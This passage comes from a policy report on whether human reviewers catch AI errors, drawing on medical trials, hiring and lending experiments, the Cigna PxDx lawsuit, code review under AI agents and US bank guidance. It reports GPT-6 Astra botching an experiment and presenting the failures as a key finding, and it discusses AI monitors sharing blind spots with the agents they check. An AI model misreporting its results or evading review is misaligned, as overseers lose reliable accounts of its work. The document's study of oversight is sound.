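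These last figures rest on few cases, and the researchers did not control which answers came with convincing citations. They also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsidering may explain part of the overall gain. The doctors answered written questions and did not treat patients.

Explanations from the software do not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. This is a further reason to show reviewers the patient's file as well as the software's explanations.

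*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports better results from a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung cases with and without AI assistance, in randomised order. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, or 2.3 per cent. In 32 diagnoses a pathologist became less accurate after seeing the software's prediction, and only 12 of these counted as harm from adopting its mistake. Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

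The conditions favoured the reviewers. They were specialists who could examine the tissue themselves, and the software was rarely wrong. The figure of 12 does not mean that the pathologists caught the other 108 errors, since they may have been wrong in some of those cases without the software too. The trial compares pathologists with and without AI, so the improvements do not show that a pathologist's check made the software more accurate.

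*AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion, but did not reliably beat the AI alone.

No one in these trials had to check a long AI-written document, as a drug maker's quality unit must. Checking was unusually easy in the dermatology study because it left out questions with more than five cited passages, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for the doctors. A reviewer of a master production record has to notice a missing step with nothing highlighted, so the catch rate for that task could well be lower than the doctors' one in three.

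### Recruiters and loan officers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and chose how much borrowed money to return in a game, as a stand-in for repaying a loan.

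The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

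- 460 had no AI
- 474 saw recommendations from the fair model
- 477 saw recommendations from the generic model, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), found that the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. The generic model made their choices less favourable to women and Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people still acted on their own preferences, and some overrode the model to do so.

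The experiment is a hard test of human review because participants saw the same six characteristics as the generic model and had no CV or bank statement that might have shown a recommendation to be wrong. They were also paid according to how well a chosen applicant performed, which gave them a reason to follow any model they thought was accurate. Adding up numbers is a crude substitute for a job, but the sample was large and experienced, and the pressure to put results first is realistic. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

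A recruiter who can override automated outputs and has been warned about bias may therefore still pass the bias on. The ICO found a different failure in UK recruitment, where managers often did not look at low-scoring candidates.

### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the software or deciding not to use it, and the reviewer may take the blame for the software's errors.

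Green's remedy would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine both claims before the agency adopted the system.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the claim about people's abilities, and its researchers reached a similar conclusion about the remedy. They recommend moving from individual reviewers to a wider system that monitors the decisions people and software produce together, gives reviewers data on their own performance and lets them explain overrides. The Centre's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), presents this as advice for putting the EU's AI Act into practice, and the advice is not binding.

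The medical studies show that Green's claim is too strong if it means that reviewers are useless, since dermatologists rejected nearly all the wrong answers that lacked convincing support. Crootof and colleagues also reply that lawmakers may want a human for reasons other than catching errors, such as treating people with dignity. That reason justifies a rule like Article 22 better than a rule about nursing care, because a patient still goes without treatment if a courteous reviewer misses the errors.

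Green's point about legitimacy is harder to test in an experiment, because it concerns how organisations use the reviewer's presence. A lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna provides some evidence.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica reported on internal Cigna records it had examined with The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each claim with a list of the conditions for which the company accepted a given test or treatment. If a claim did not match, the software marked it for refusal, and one of Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches.

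The records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so a refusal affects who pays but does not prevent care. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna later called the resulting lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small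 subset of services goes through PxDx.

The suit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, was filed in federal court in California in July 2023. Ziegler notes that it concerns employer-sponsored health plans, so the Medicare Advantage rules do not apply. The plaintiffs rely partly on the plans' wording, which they say promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. Green warned about using human reviewers in this way. Cigna was relying on the doctors' presence to defend a process in which, according to the plaintiffs, the doctors decided nothing.

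The judge, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, did not accept the argument. He held in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna could not reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms, and let some also continue under California's unfair competition law, Courthouse News reported.

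Like the UnitedHealth ruling, this one came before trial, so it does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. He also found that the insurance claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had never gone through PxDx.

Two plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, both sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel suit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*,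 concerns the same system.

### Why the override rate is a poor test

An organisation that wants to show its reviewers do more than this often starts with the override rate, because its software already records it. Suppose two reviewers at a benefits office, Olsen and Reid, each handle 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a year and change 100 of them.

Olsen works with an accurate model and reads every file, while Reid works with a much less accurate one and reads none. Reid's manager once remarked that a reviewer who never overrides looks careless, so Reid reverses every hundredth decision.

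| | Olsen | Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions handled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Software's errors | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 90 | 10 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | 10 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 1,080 |

Olsen and Reid override the software at the same rate, but Olsen removes four-fifths of its errors, while Reid leaves 80 more errors than the software made. The office would do better without his review.

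The reason is that the override rate mixes three quantities. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The total is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 for Olsen and 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 for Reid, or about 0.01 in both cases. An office that knows only the total cannot work out any of the three rates behind it.

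Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. The dermatologists corrected about 34 per cent of CORA's wrong answers and spoiled about 10 per cent of its right ones. At those rates, they would improve on a system only if it was wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time, and CORA was wrong in 12.5 per cent of decisions. That threshold is rough, because people may trust a worse system less, which would probably change the rates. But it illustrates why adding a reviewer of fixed ability becomes less useful, and eventually harmful, as software improves.

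A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, some professionals overrode the fair model to follow their own preferences about gender or nationality. Those overrides would have counted as evidence of independent judgment, even though they made the outcome less fair.

The rate is still useful, but only for deciding what to investigate. If an office distributes cases from the same software at random and one reviewer changes 8 per cent while everyone else changes 1 per cent, the office should find out why. A sudden fall in the rate after a software update is also worth investigating.

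### Better tests of a reviewer

The office can measure *c* directly by planting errors. It inserts cases with outputs it knows are wrong, counts how many the reviewer corrects, and removes the planted cases before anyone receives a letter. If Olsen corrects 40 out of 50, her true catch rate is probably between about 67 and 89 per cent. Reid, who reverses every hundredth case, would probably catch none of the 50. Planting some correct outputs that look suspicious would measure *f* as well.

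Planted errors have to resemble real ones. An office that planted only mistakes like the unsupported answers in the dermatology study might conclude that its reviewers resist 92 per cent of errors, when the same reviewers would resist about 35 per cent of errors that came with a plausible citation. The most useful planted errors are ones the software has actually made and someone found later, including omissions.

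In a blind second review, another person decides a random sample of cases from the original papers, without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's decision. This catches errors that nobody thought to plant. In a sample of 200 cases from each reviewer, the second reviewer would expect to find about 22 wrong decisions left by Reid and probably none left by Olsen. At six minutes a case, each sample takes 20 hours.

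The blinding matters because a second person who sees the software's answer may be drawn to the same mistake. But a blind reviewer can also be wrong, as the dermatologists were on 29 per cent of questions when they worked alone, so someone has to settle disagreements. The US inspector general's study of 250 Medicare Advantage denials also checked a random sample, although it assessed the insurers' decisions rather than individual reviewers.

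Time per case is the easiest test of whether review took place. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so that figure is strong evidence against review. A longer time doesn't confirm review, since six minutes shows only that the file was open that long.

Review time also becomes a misleading measure if managers turn it into a target. *Cigna Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said she kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong body part or disease. In one case a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would have led to a refusal. Day said her managers responded by telling her to work faster. A monthly table of minutes per case would have ranked her below a faster colleague who missed all of these mistakes.

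Reversals on appeal are a useful warning, especially if many concern the same rule or reviewer. They are a poor measure of accuracy because few people appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. The Medicare appeal figures are hard to interpret for the same reason.

An appeal can also repeat the original mistake. ProPublica followed the case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. On his first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier deficiency, which only a test could have detected. An outside reviewer reversed the refusal seven months after the test. An office that counted only internal appeals would have recorded the original refusal as correct. In drug manufacturing, nobody can appeal a defective procedure. The nearest equivalents are complaints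 and recalls, which come after patients have used the product.

### What regulators ask for

No binding rule in any of the four fields requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor comes closest, with a voluntary checklist that includes planted errors and audits. The Spanish regulator's guidance includes a form of time test based on pages per minute. CMS requires Medicare Advantage plans to publish appeal figures but does not require an independent check.

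The EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires makers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee them stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, though. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which flawed AI suggestions made clinicians less accurate even after training in AI literacy.

Under its 1982 policy guide, FDA expects evidence that a computer used for checking is at least as accurate as a human checker. A company that keeps the human checker does not have to show how accurate that person is. To compare the two, a company would first have to measure the accuracy of its human checkers.

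## Can people review what agents produce?

Once an organisation knows how long a review takes and how many errors its reviewers catch, it can work out how many reviewers it needs and how many errors will still get through. AI agents change the number of outputs far more than they change the other inputs to that calculation.

### The staffing arithmetic

The number of reviewers follows from three figures:

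reviewers = outputs per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes each person can review per day

Suppose agents produce 10,000 outputs a day, and a person needs six minutes to review each one. That is 1,000 hours of review a day. If each person can review for six hours a day, the organisation needs 167 reviewers.

The errors that get through depend partly on other figures:

errors that pass = outputs × share that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that reviewers miss

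If 2 per cent of the outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 70 per cent of those, they stop 140 of the 200 errors each day and miss 60. The table shows the results for other inputs. All the figures are illustrative except 34 per cent, which is roughly the share of wrong answers that the dermatologists stopped in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

| Scenario | Reviewers | Errors that pass each day |
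|---|---|---|
| 10,000 outputs, 6 minutes each, 2% wrong, 70% caught | 167 | 60 |
| Same, but only 1% wrong | 167 | 30 |
| Same, but reviewers catch 85% | 167 | 30 |
| Same, but 3 minutes each | 84 | 60 |
| Same, but 1 minute each and reviewers catch 34% | 28 | 132 |
| Same, but 100,000 outputs | 1,667 | 600 |
| 100,000 outputs, only 0.2% wrong | 1,667 | 60 |

If a rule requires a person to look at every output, software that errs once in 500 outputs needs as many reviewers as software that errs once in 50. The work also gets duller as the software improves. In the first row, a reviewer catches an error about every seven hours of reviewing. In the last row, it is about every 71 hours, or once in 12 working days. A reviewer who has found no errors for two weeks may well stop expecting any.

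Volume matters most because the other inputs have limits. An organisation can cut the minutes per review only until its staff stop reading, and six hours of review a day is already a generous assumption for one person. Houck (2026), *What are code reviews even for?*, a newsletter from the software company DX, cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7 per cent of their time reviewing code, or 34 minutes of an eight-hour day. At that rate, 10,000 six-minute reviews would fill the daily review time of nearly 1,800 people.

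The table also leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers spoil. Review would do net harm if reviewers spoiled more than 1.4 per cent of correct outputs in the first row, or more than 0.14 per cent in the last.

### Duties that grow with output, and duties that grow with complaints

The number of reviewers needed depends on which outputs the law requires people to review. Medicare Advantage plans need a clinician to review only refusals based on medical necessity. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 3.2 million refusals in 2023 would have taken about 400 full-time clinicians across the industry, compared with about 6,300 for all of the nearly 50 million requests. The true need is lower than 400 because some refusals rest on other grounds.

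The clinicians' workload grows with the number of requests the plan refuses, because approvals take none of their time. The plan partly controls that number. If doctors' offices began filing requests with agents and doubled the volume, a plan that refused the same share would need twice as many clinicians. It could instead approve a larger share, which would cost it money but leave fewer patients without care.

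In drug manufacturing, agents do not speed up production, so the number of batch records still depends on the plant. But agents can propose many more revisions to documents. Suppose a company has 300 procedures, revises each one every two years, and spends two hours of its quality unit's time on each revision. That comes to 25 hours a month. If an agent proposed a better version of every procedure every month, the unit would need 600 hours a month, or five people doing nothing else. The company could reduce this work by adopting fewer revisions, because the quality unit has to approve only the procedures that the company means to use. However, the condition that FDA set for Purolea, read literally, covers every recommendation an agent makes, so the unit would have to review even the revisions that the company did not adopt.

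Under EU data protection law, the workload depends on whether a firm qualifies for an exception in Article 22. A firm without one must involve a person in every significant decision, so it needs the 167 reviewers. Firms with an exception, and most firms in the UK, have to review only the decisions that people challenge. If people challenged 2 per cent of 10,000 decisions a day, and each challenge took half an hour to review, 17 reviewers could handle them.

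Those 17 people might still be enough if the firm made ten times as many decisions. A bank that reset its customers' credit limits every week instead of every few months would make many more decisions about the same people, but customers who were content with their limits would not complain more often as a result. Better software should also reduce the number of challenges, though some people will always contest a correct refusal.

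This saves time only if few people complain, and few do partly because complaining takes effort. A customer's own AI agent could write and send a challenge in seconds. If people challenged 20 per cent of decisions, the half-hour reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, the same as spending six minutes reviewing every decision.

A US lender is not required to have any human reviewers, however many applications its model refuses. From January 2027, Colorado's right to a review will require some, in proportion to the number of requests.

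### What a clean sample proves

People could check a random sample instead of reading everything. If an organisation finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen outputs, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all outputs are wrong.

If 1 per cent of outputs were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors (0.99 to the power of 300). A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample is three divided by the sample size, so a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 outputs with no errors.

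A sample of 300 gives nearly the same assurance about 10,000 outputs as about a million, so sampling, unlike per-item review, does not take more work as volume grows. At six minutes each, 300 reviews take 30 hours, which is six hours' work for five people. Reviewing all 10,000 outputs would take 167 people the same six hours.

Reviewers miss errors in a sample too. If they catch only 70 per cent of errors, finding none in the sample shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for perfect reviewers. If perfect reviewers find one error, their limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

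Reviewing a sample also corrects few errors by itself. If 2 per cent of 10,000 outputs were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about six of the 200 errors, and the other 194 or so would go out as before. Sampling protects people only if the organisation holds the outputs until it has the result, or stops the agent and fixes the cause when the result is bad.

### What breaks the inference

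An agent that misreads a rule misreads it in every case where it applies. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 10,000 requests a day and wrongly refuses all 60 requests for a certain wheelchair. That is an error rate of 0.6 per cent, and a random sample of 300 would miss all 60 errors about one time in six. If the sample caught one or two, a manager might reasonably accept that error rate, although everyone who needed that wheelchair got the wrong answer. The insurer could sample each type of request separately, but with 20 types and 300 reviews of each, it would need 100 reviewers to do 6,000 reviews a day and would lose much of the saving from automation.

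A sample describes only the system that produced it, and that system may soon change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers got access to three new generations of AI model between September 2025 and February 2026. If the company had relied on a clean sample from August, it would have needed a new one after each release. New instructions or a different mix of customers can also make an old sample useless.

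Daily samples usually miss rare, severe errors. If one output in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, such as a procedure with the wrong dose, there is about one a day, and a daily sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. To show that such mistakes are rarer than one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 30,000 outputs and find none. That would take 3,000 hours, three times as long as reviewing every output from one day.

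**A person's right to have their own case considered.** The Medicare rule on refusals and Article 22 both apply to each person's case, so reviewing a sample of decisions cannot satisfy either. If a plan wrongly ended a patient's rehabilitation, proof that 99 per cent of its other decisions were correct does not help her. Drug manufacturing involves no such individual right, and firms already test samples of their tubes, but the quality unit must still review every batch's records.

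### What happened when agents arrived in software

Software companies met this problem before insurers and drug makers did. A programmer proposes a change to a product's code in a pull request, and a colleague customarily reads it before it goes in. Most companies are not legally required to do this, so their records show what organisations do with a review step they are free to weaken.

The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton have the broadest data, covering 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises their results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers opened 35.7 per cent more pull requests but finished about 13.7 per cent more of their listed tasks. Approval took 56.1 per cent longer. Requests waited longer for a reviewer, and reviewers spent longer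 on them and left more comments. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams under this pressure end up rubber-stamping, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study.

Hiring would not shorten the queue quickly. People who already knew the code did 82.8 per cent of the reviews, and that knowledge takes time to build. Nurses also need time to learn Medicare's coverage criteria, and quality specialists need time to learn at what temperature a cream separates.

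He and colleagues describe a much steeper rise at one company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the company handled 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, and it attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI in its own labels. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

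| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The first row and the growth in volume together imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without writing anything.

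Chen and Stratton found reviewers reading more closely, while He and colleagues found them reading less. The difference in volume may explain this. Reviewers with a third more work can let the queue grow, but with three times as much, they can't keep up if they slow down. The company also had a public target for merged pull requests but none for the depth of review.

Houck cites a paper reporting that at Meta, code per change rose 106 per cent in a year and changes per developer rose 51 per cent. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now sends reviewers about three times as much code. Some large groups at Meta have thousands of changes waiting. The assumption of a constant six minutes per review therefore looks optimistic, because agents can make each output longer as well as produce more of them. Earlier data from the analytics firm Faros AI, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability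 Paradox* (2026), showed that teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, while review time rose 91 per cent.

In public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, people review agents' pull requests less often than those of human programmers and merge them faster, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The gap in review rates has been narrowing. A review can also involve less independent checking than it used to. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code themselves.

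Defects appear to have risen less than these figures might suggest. Faros AI counted 9 per cent more bugs, a much smaller increase than in merged changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not rush to fix their AI-written code after merging it. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss outages, code that is harder to maintain, and any defect nobody has noticed.

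A health plan probably could not cut back its reviews as safely as programmers can. Programmers run automatic tests on their code, and a broken program often fails visibly. But when an agent misses a line in the therapist's notes, its refusal letter looks the same as a correct one, and the patient may not know enough to object.

### AI systems as first reviewers

AI can write more than people can read, so the obvious remedy is to have an AI reviewer check every output and pass only the doubtful ones to people. This is review by exception, with a language model flagging the exceptions instead of fixed limits like those a drug maker sets for a mixer.

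Suppose an AI reviewer flags 90 per cent of the 200 wrong outputs in the first example, along with 5 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones. Twelve people can then review the 670 flagged outputs. If they again catch 70 per cent of the errors they see, 74 errors pass each day, compared with 60 when 167 people read everything. That is a good result for so few reviewers. But if the AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the outputs and flags only 30 per cent of the errors, 158 pass. In both cases, the organisation would see about a dozen busy reviewers and a steady stream of flags. It could tell the cases apart only by having people check outputs that the AI did not flag.

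An AI reviewer may well share blind spots with the agent whose work it checks. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not make a model favor its own output less and could make it favor that output more. The reviewer may also be no more skilled than the agent. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

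Many companies nevertheless rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47 per cent of 377 engineers and managers surveyed said their organisations did this. Only 14 per cent said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells a separate AI review tool and stands to gain if companies worry about agents checking their own code, so the figures call for some caution. Having a different developer's model review the code should remove a model's preference for its own output, but two models trained on similar material may still misread the same rule.

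Checking an agent's work can also be as hard as doing it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. It gave the models too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The result would look plausible to someone who read only the report, and a reviewer would have to open the settings and the raw runs to catch the mistake. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a similar example from design work, where an AI judge could detect a faked image only by opening the three-dimensional project behind it, which a judge that cannot reliably operate the design software will not do.

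AI reviewers do better where the standard is clear. The Center for AI Safety also notes that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, though OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. Epoch has partly automated its basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try. Tasks can move from human to AI review one at a time, as evidence for each becomes available.

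Software can also rank outputs so that people read the riskiest first. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that used simple signs, such as the size of a change and the types of file, to predict which of the agents' pull requests would take the most effort to review. Maintainers who read only the fifth it ranked highest would see 69 per cent of the laborious ones, compared with 20 per cent in a random fifth. An organisation that could predict errors equally well would need 34 reviewers instead of 167, and they would see 138 of the 200 errors. But errors are harder to predict than effort, because an omission leaves few signs in the output.

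*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who did not. Teams with the worst backlogs may be the most eager to try AI review, which would hide some of its benefit. Developers found AI review more useful when their organisation gave them time and support for reviewing, when code authors checked their changes more before submitting them, and when reviewers concentrated on what mattered most.

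### Whether the rules leave room for an AI reviewer

Of the three rules that require human review, the Medicare Advantage rule leaves the most room for automation. A plan may let an AI system approve every clear request and send the rest to clinicians, as in the arrangement with 12 reviewers instead of 167, but it may not let the system refuse them. A plan could also use AI to improve the clinician's review, for instance by having a second system search each file for evidence in favour of coverage and show it beside the original notes. That would reduce the risk that the clinician misses important evidence left out of the first system's summary.

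The rules for drug makers are stricter about who approves than about how they prepare. Section 211.22 gives the decision to the quality unit, and neither that section nor the Purolea letter forbids the unit to use software beforehand. An AI system could compare a draft master record with the nine items it must contain, recalculate the weights and list the doubtful passages. A specialist could then spend her two hours on those passages and on looking for steps that both this system and the one that wrote the draft might have missed. It is uncertain whether she may skim the rest. FDA's 1982 policy guide says a computer must check at least as accurately as a person. If FDA applied that test here, a firm would find it hard to meet with a model whose comments on the same document may change from day to day.

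Under EU data protection law, an AI reviewer does not count as human involvement in a decision. If one system refuses a loan and another confirms the refusal, the decision is still solely automated, and so is every refusal that an AI reviewer does not pass to a person. Firms can therefore use the arrangement with 12 reviewers only where the law permits solely automated decisions, under an exception in the EU or with the Article 22C safeguards in the UK. In both places, a person must handle any challenge to a decision, though software may gather the file.

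US credit law places no limit on AI reviewers. A second AI system could compare each refusal notice with the record of what the scoring model used, and stop any notice whose stated reasons do not match. The rules on reasons badly need this check, which takes little judgment but which loan officers rarely have time to do. In Colorado, however, a person must do the review that a refused applicant can request.

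## Are regulators moving from checking outputs to supervising systems?

Several authorities now want organisations to classify an AI system by the harm it could do, test it, monitor it, and use the results to decide how much people should check. Under this approach, many individual outputs would go unread. So far, the texts that adopt it are mostly guidance, drafts or law that does not yet apply, and none has removed an existing duty to review. A Medicare Advantage plan must still have a clinician review every refusal based on medical necessity, and a drug maker's quality unit must still approve every procedure.

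US bank regulators have written the most about agents, in a field where federal law never required human review of a refusal.

### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

Bank examiners inspect banks from the inside and can criticise weak controls before anyone breaks a law. From 2011 they relied on guidance about model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. According to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, each model had an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring. Banks therefore had 15 years' practice in supervising systems before AI agents arrived.

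On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced that guidance. The OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve issued the same guidance as SR 26-2. The new guidance defines a model more narrowly than before, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A model must now apply statistical, economic or financial theories, so software that follows fixed rules does not count. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

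Suppose a bank uses three tools on credit card applications. A statistical scorecard estimates the risk of default, a fixed rule refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and an AI agent reads bank statements and recommends a decision. The new guidance covers only the scorecard, even though the agent is the hardest to predict. ECOA covers refusals based on any of the three tools.

The guidance creates no duty, even for the scorecard. The OCC told banks that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, and that it will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

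The American Banker piece accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Its author expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. The piece adds that agents work in networks, where one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can spread before it reaches anything a validator would recognise as a result.

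Its legal argument is weaker. It infers that the 2011 guidance carried full supervisory force because the Government Accountability Office had classed it as a rule for congressional review, but that classification does not make guidance binding.

Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must face the risks of AI agents even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had suitable tools.

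### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC returned to the subject of agents on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The title follows an executive order from that autumn, which adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. It does not refer to a machine that surpasses humans.

The OCC's framework guides examiners on what to consider when a bank uses AI for tasks such as credit decisions, payments or customer service. Its 16 components range from permitted uses to internal audit. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably read it closely anyway, because it indicates what an examiner may ask.

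According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, Section 2.3 of the OCC's framework, on human control, defines human-in-the-loop in the usual way and human-on-the-loop as active monitoring by someone with both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. A bank may choose between them, or set the degree of involvement, based on factors including the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily the bank can reverse a mistake, and the volume of work.

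The words "practical ability" matter for agents because an employee can have the authority to intervene but be unable to prevent a loss. Suppose an agent makes 30 payments a minute, and the employee watching it needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop it. By then, the agent has made 150 payments. If the bank held every payment for ten minutes, the employee could cancel all 150. The delay would improve human control more than having a second employee watch the same screen.

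An agent that makes many decisions can do more damage before anyone notices, which could justify closer control, but it also produces more than people can approve one by one. The framework leaves the bank and its examiner to decide how volume should affect oversight.

The tiers apply the same reasoning to all of a bank's AI systems. The bank assesses each use before it starts and again after a material change, and the more serious tiers justify tighter limits on autonomy, stronger controls, more direct human oversight and more independent testing. The OCC bases the classification on the potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication does not determine the tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff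 with internal drafts.

The OCC calls its tiering method illustrative, and a bank may use another. The following table applies the factors to four invented uses.

| Use | If it goes wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Plausible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced model drafts notes of internal meetings | Staff correct the notes | Easily | Staff check their own notes |
| Rules-based agent pays suppliers | Money goes to the wrong account | Sometimes | Approval above a set amount, and a delay on the rest |
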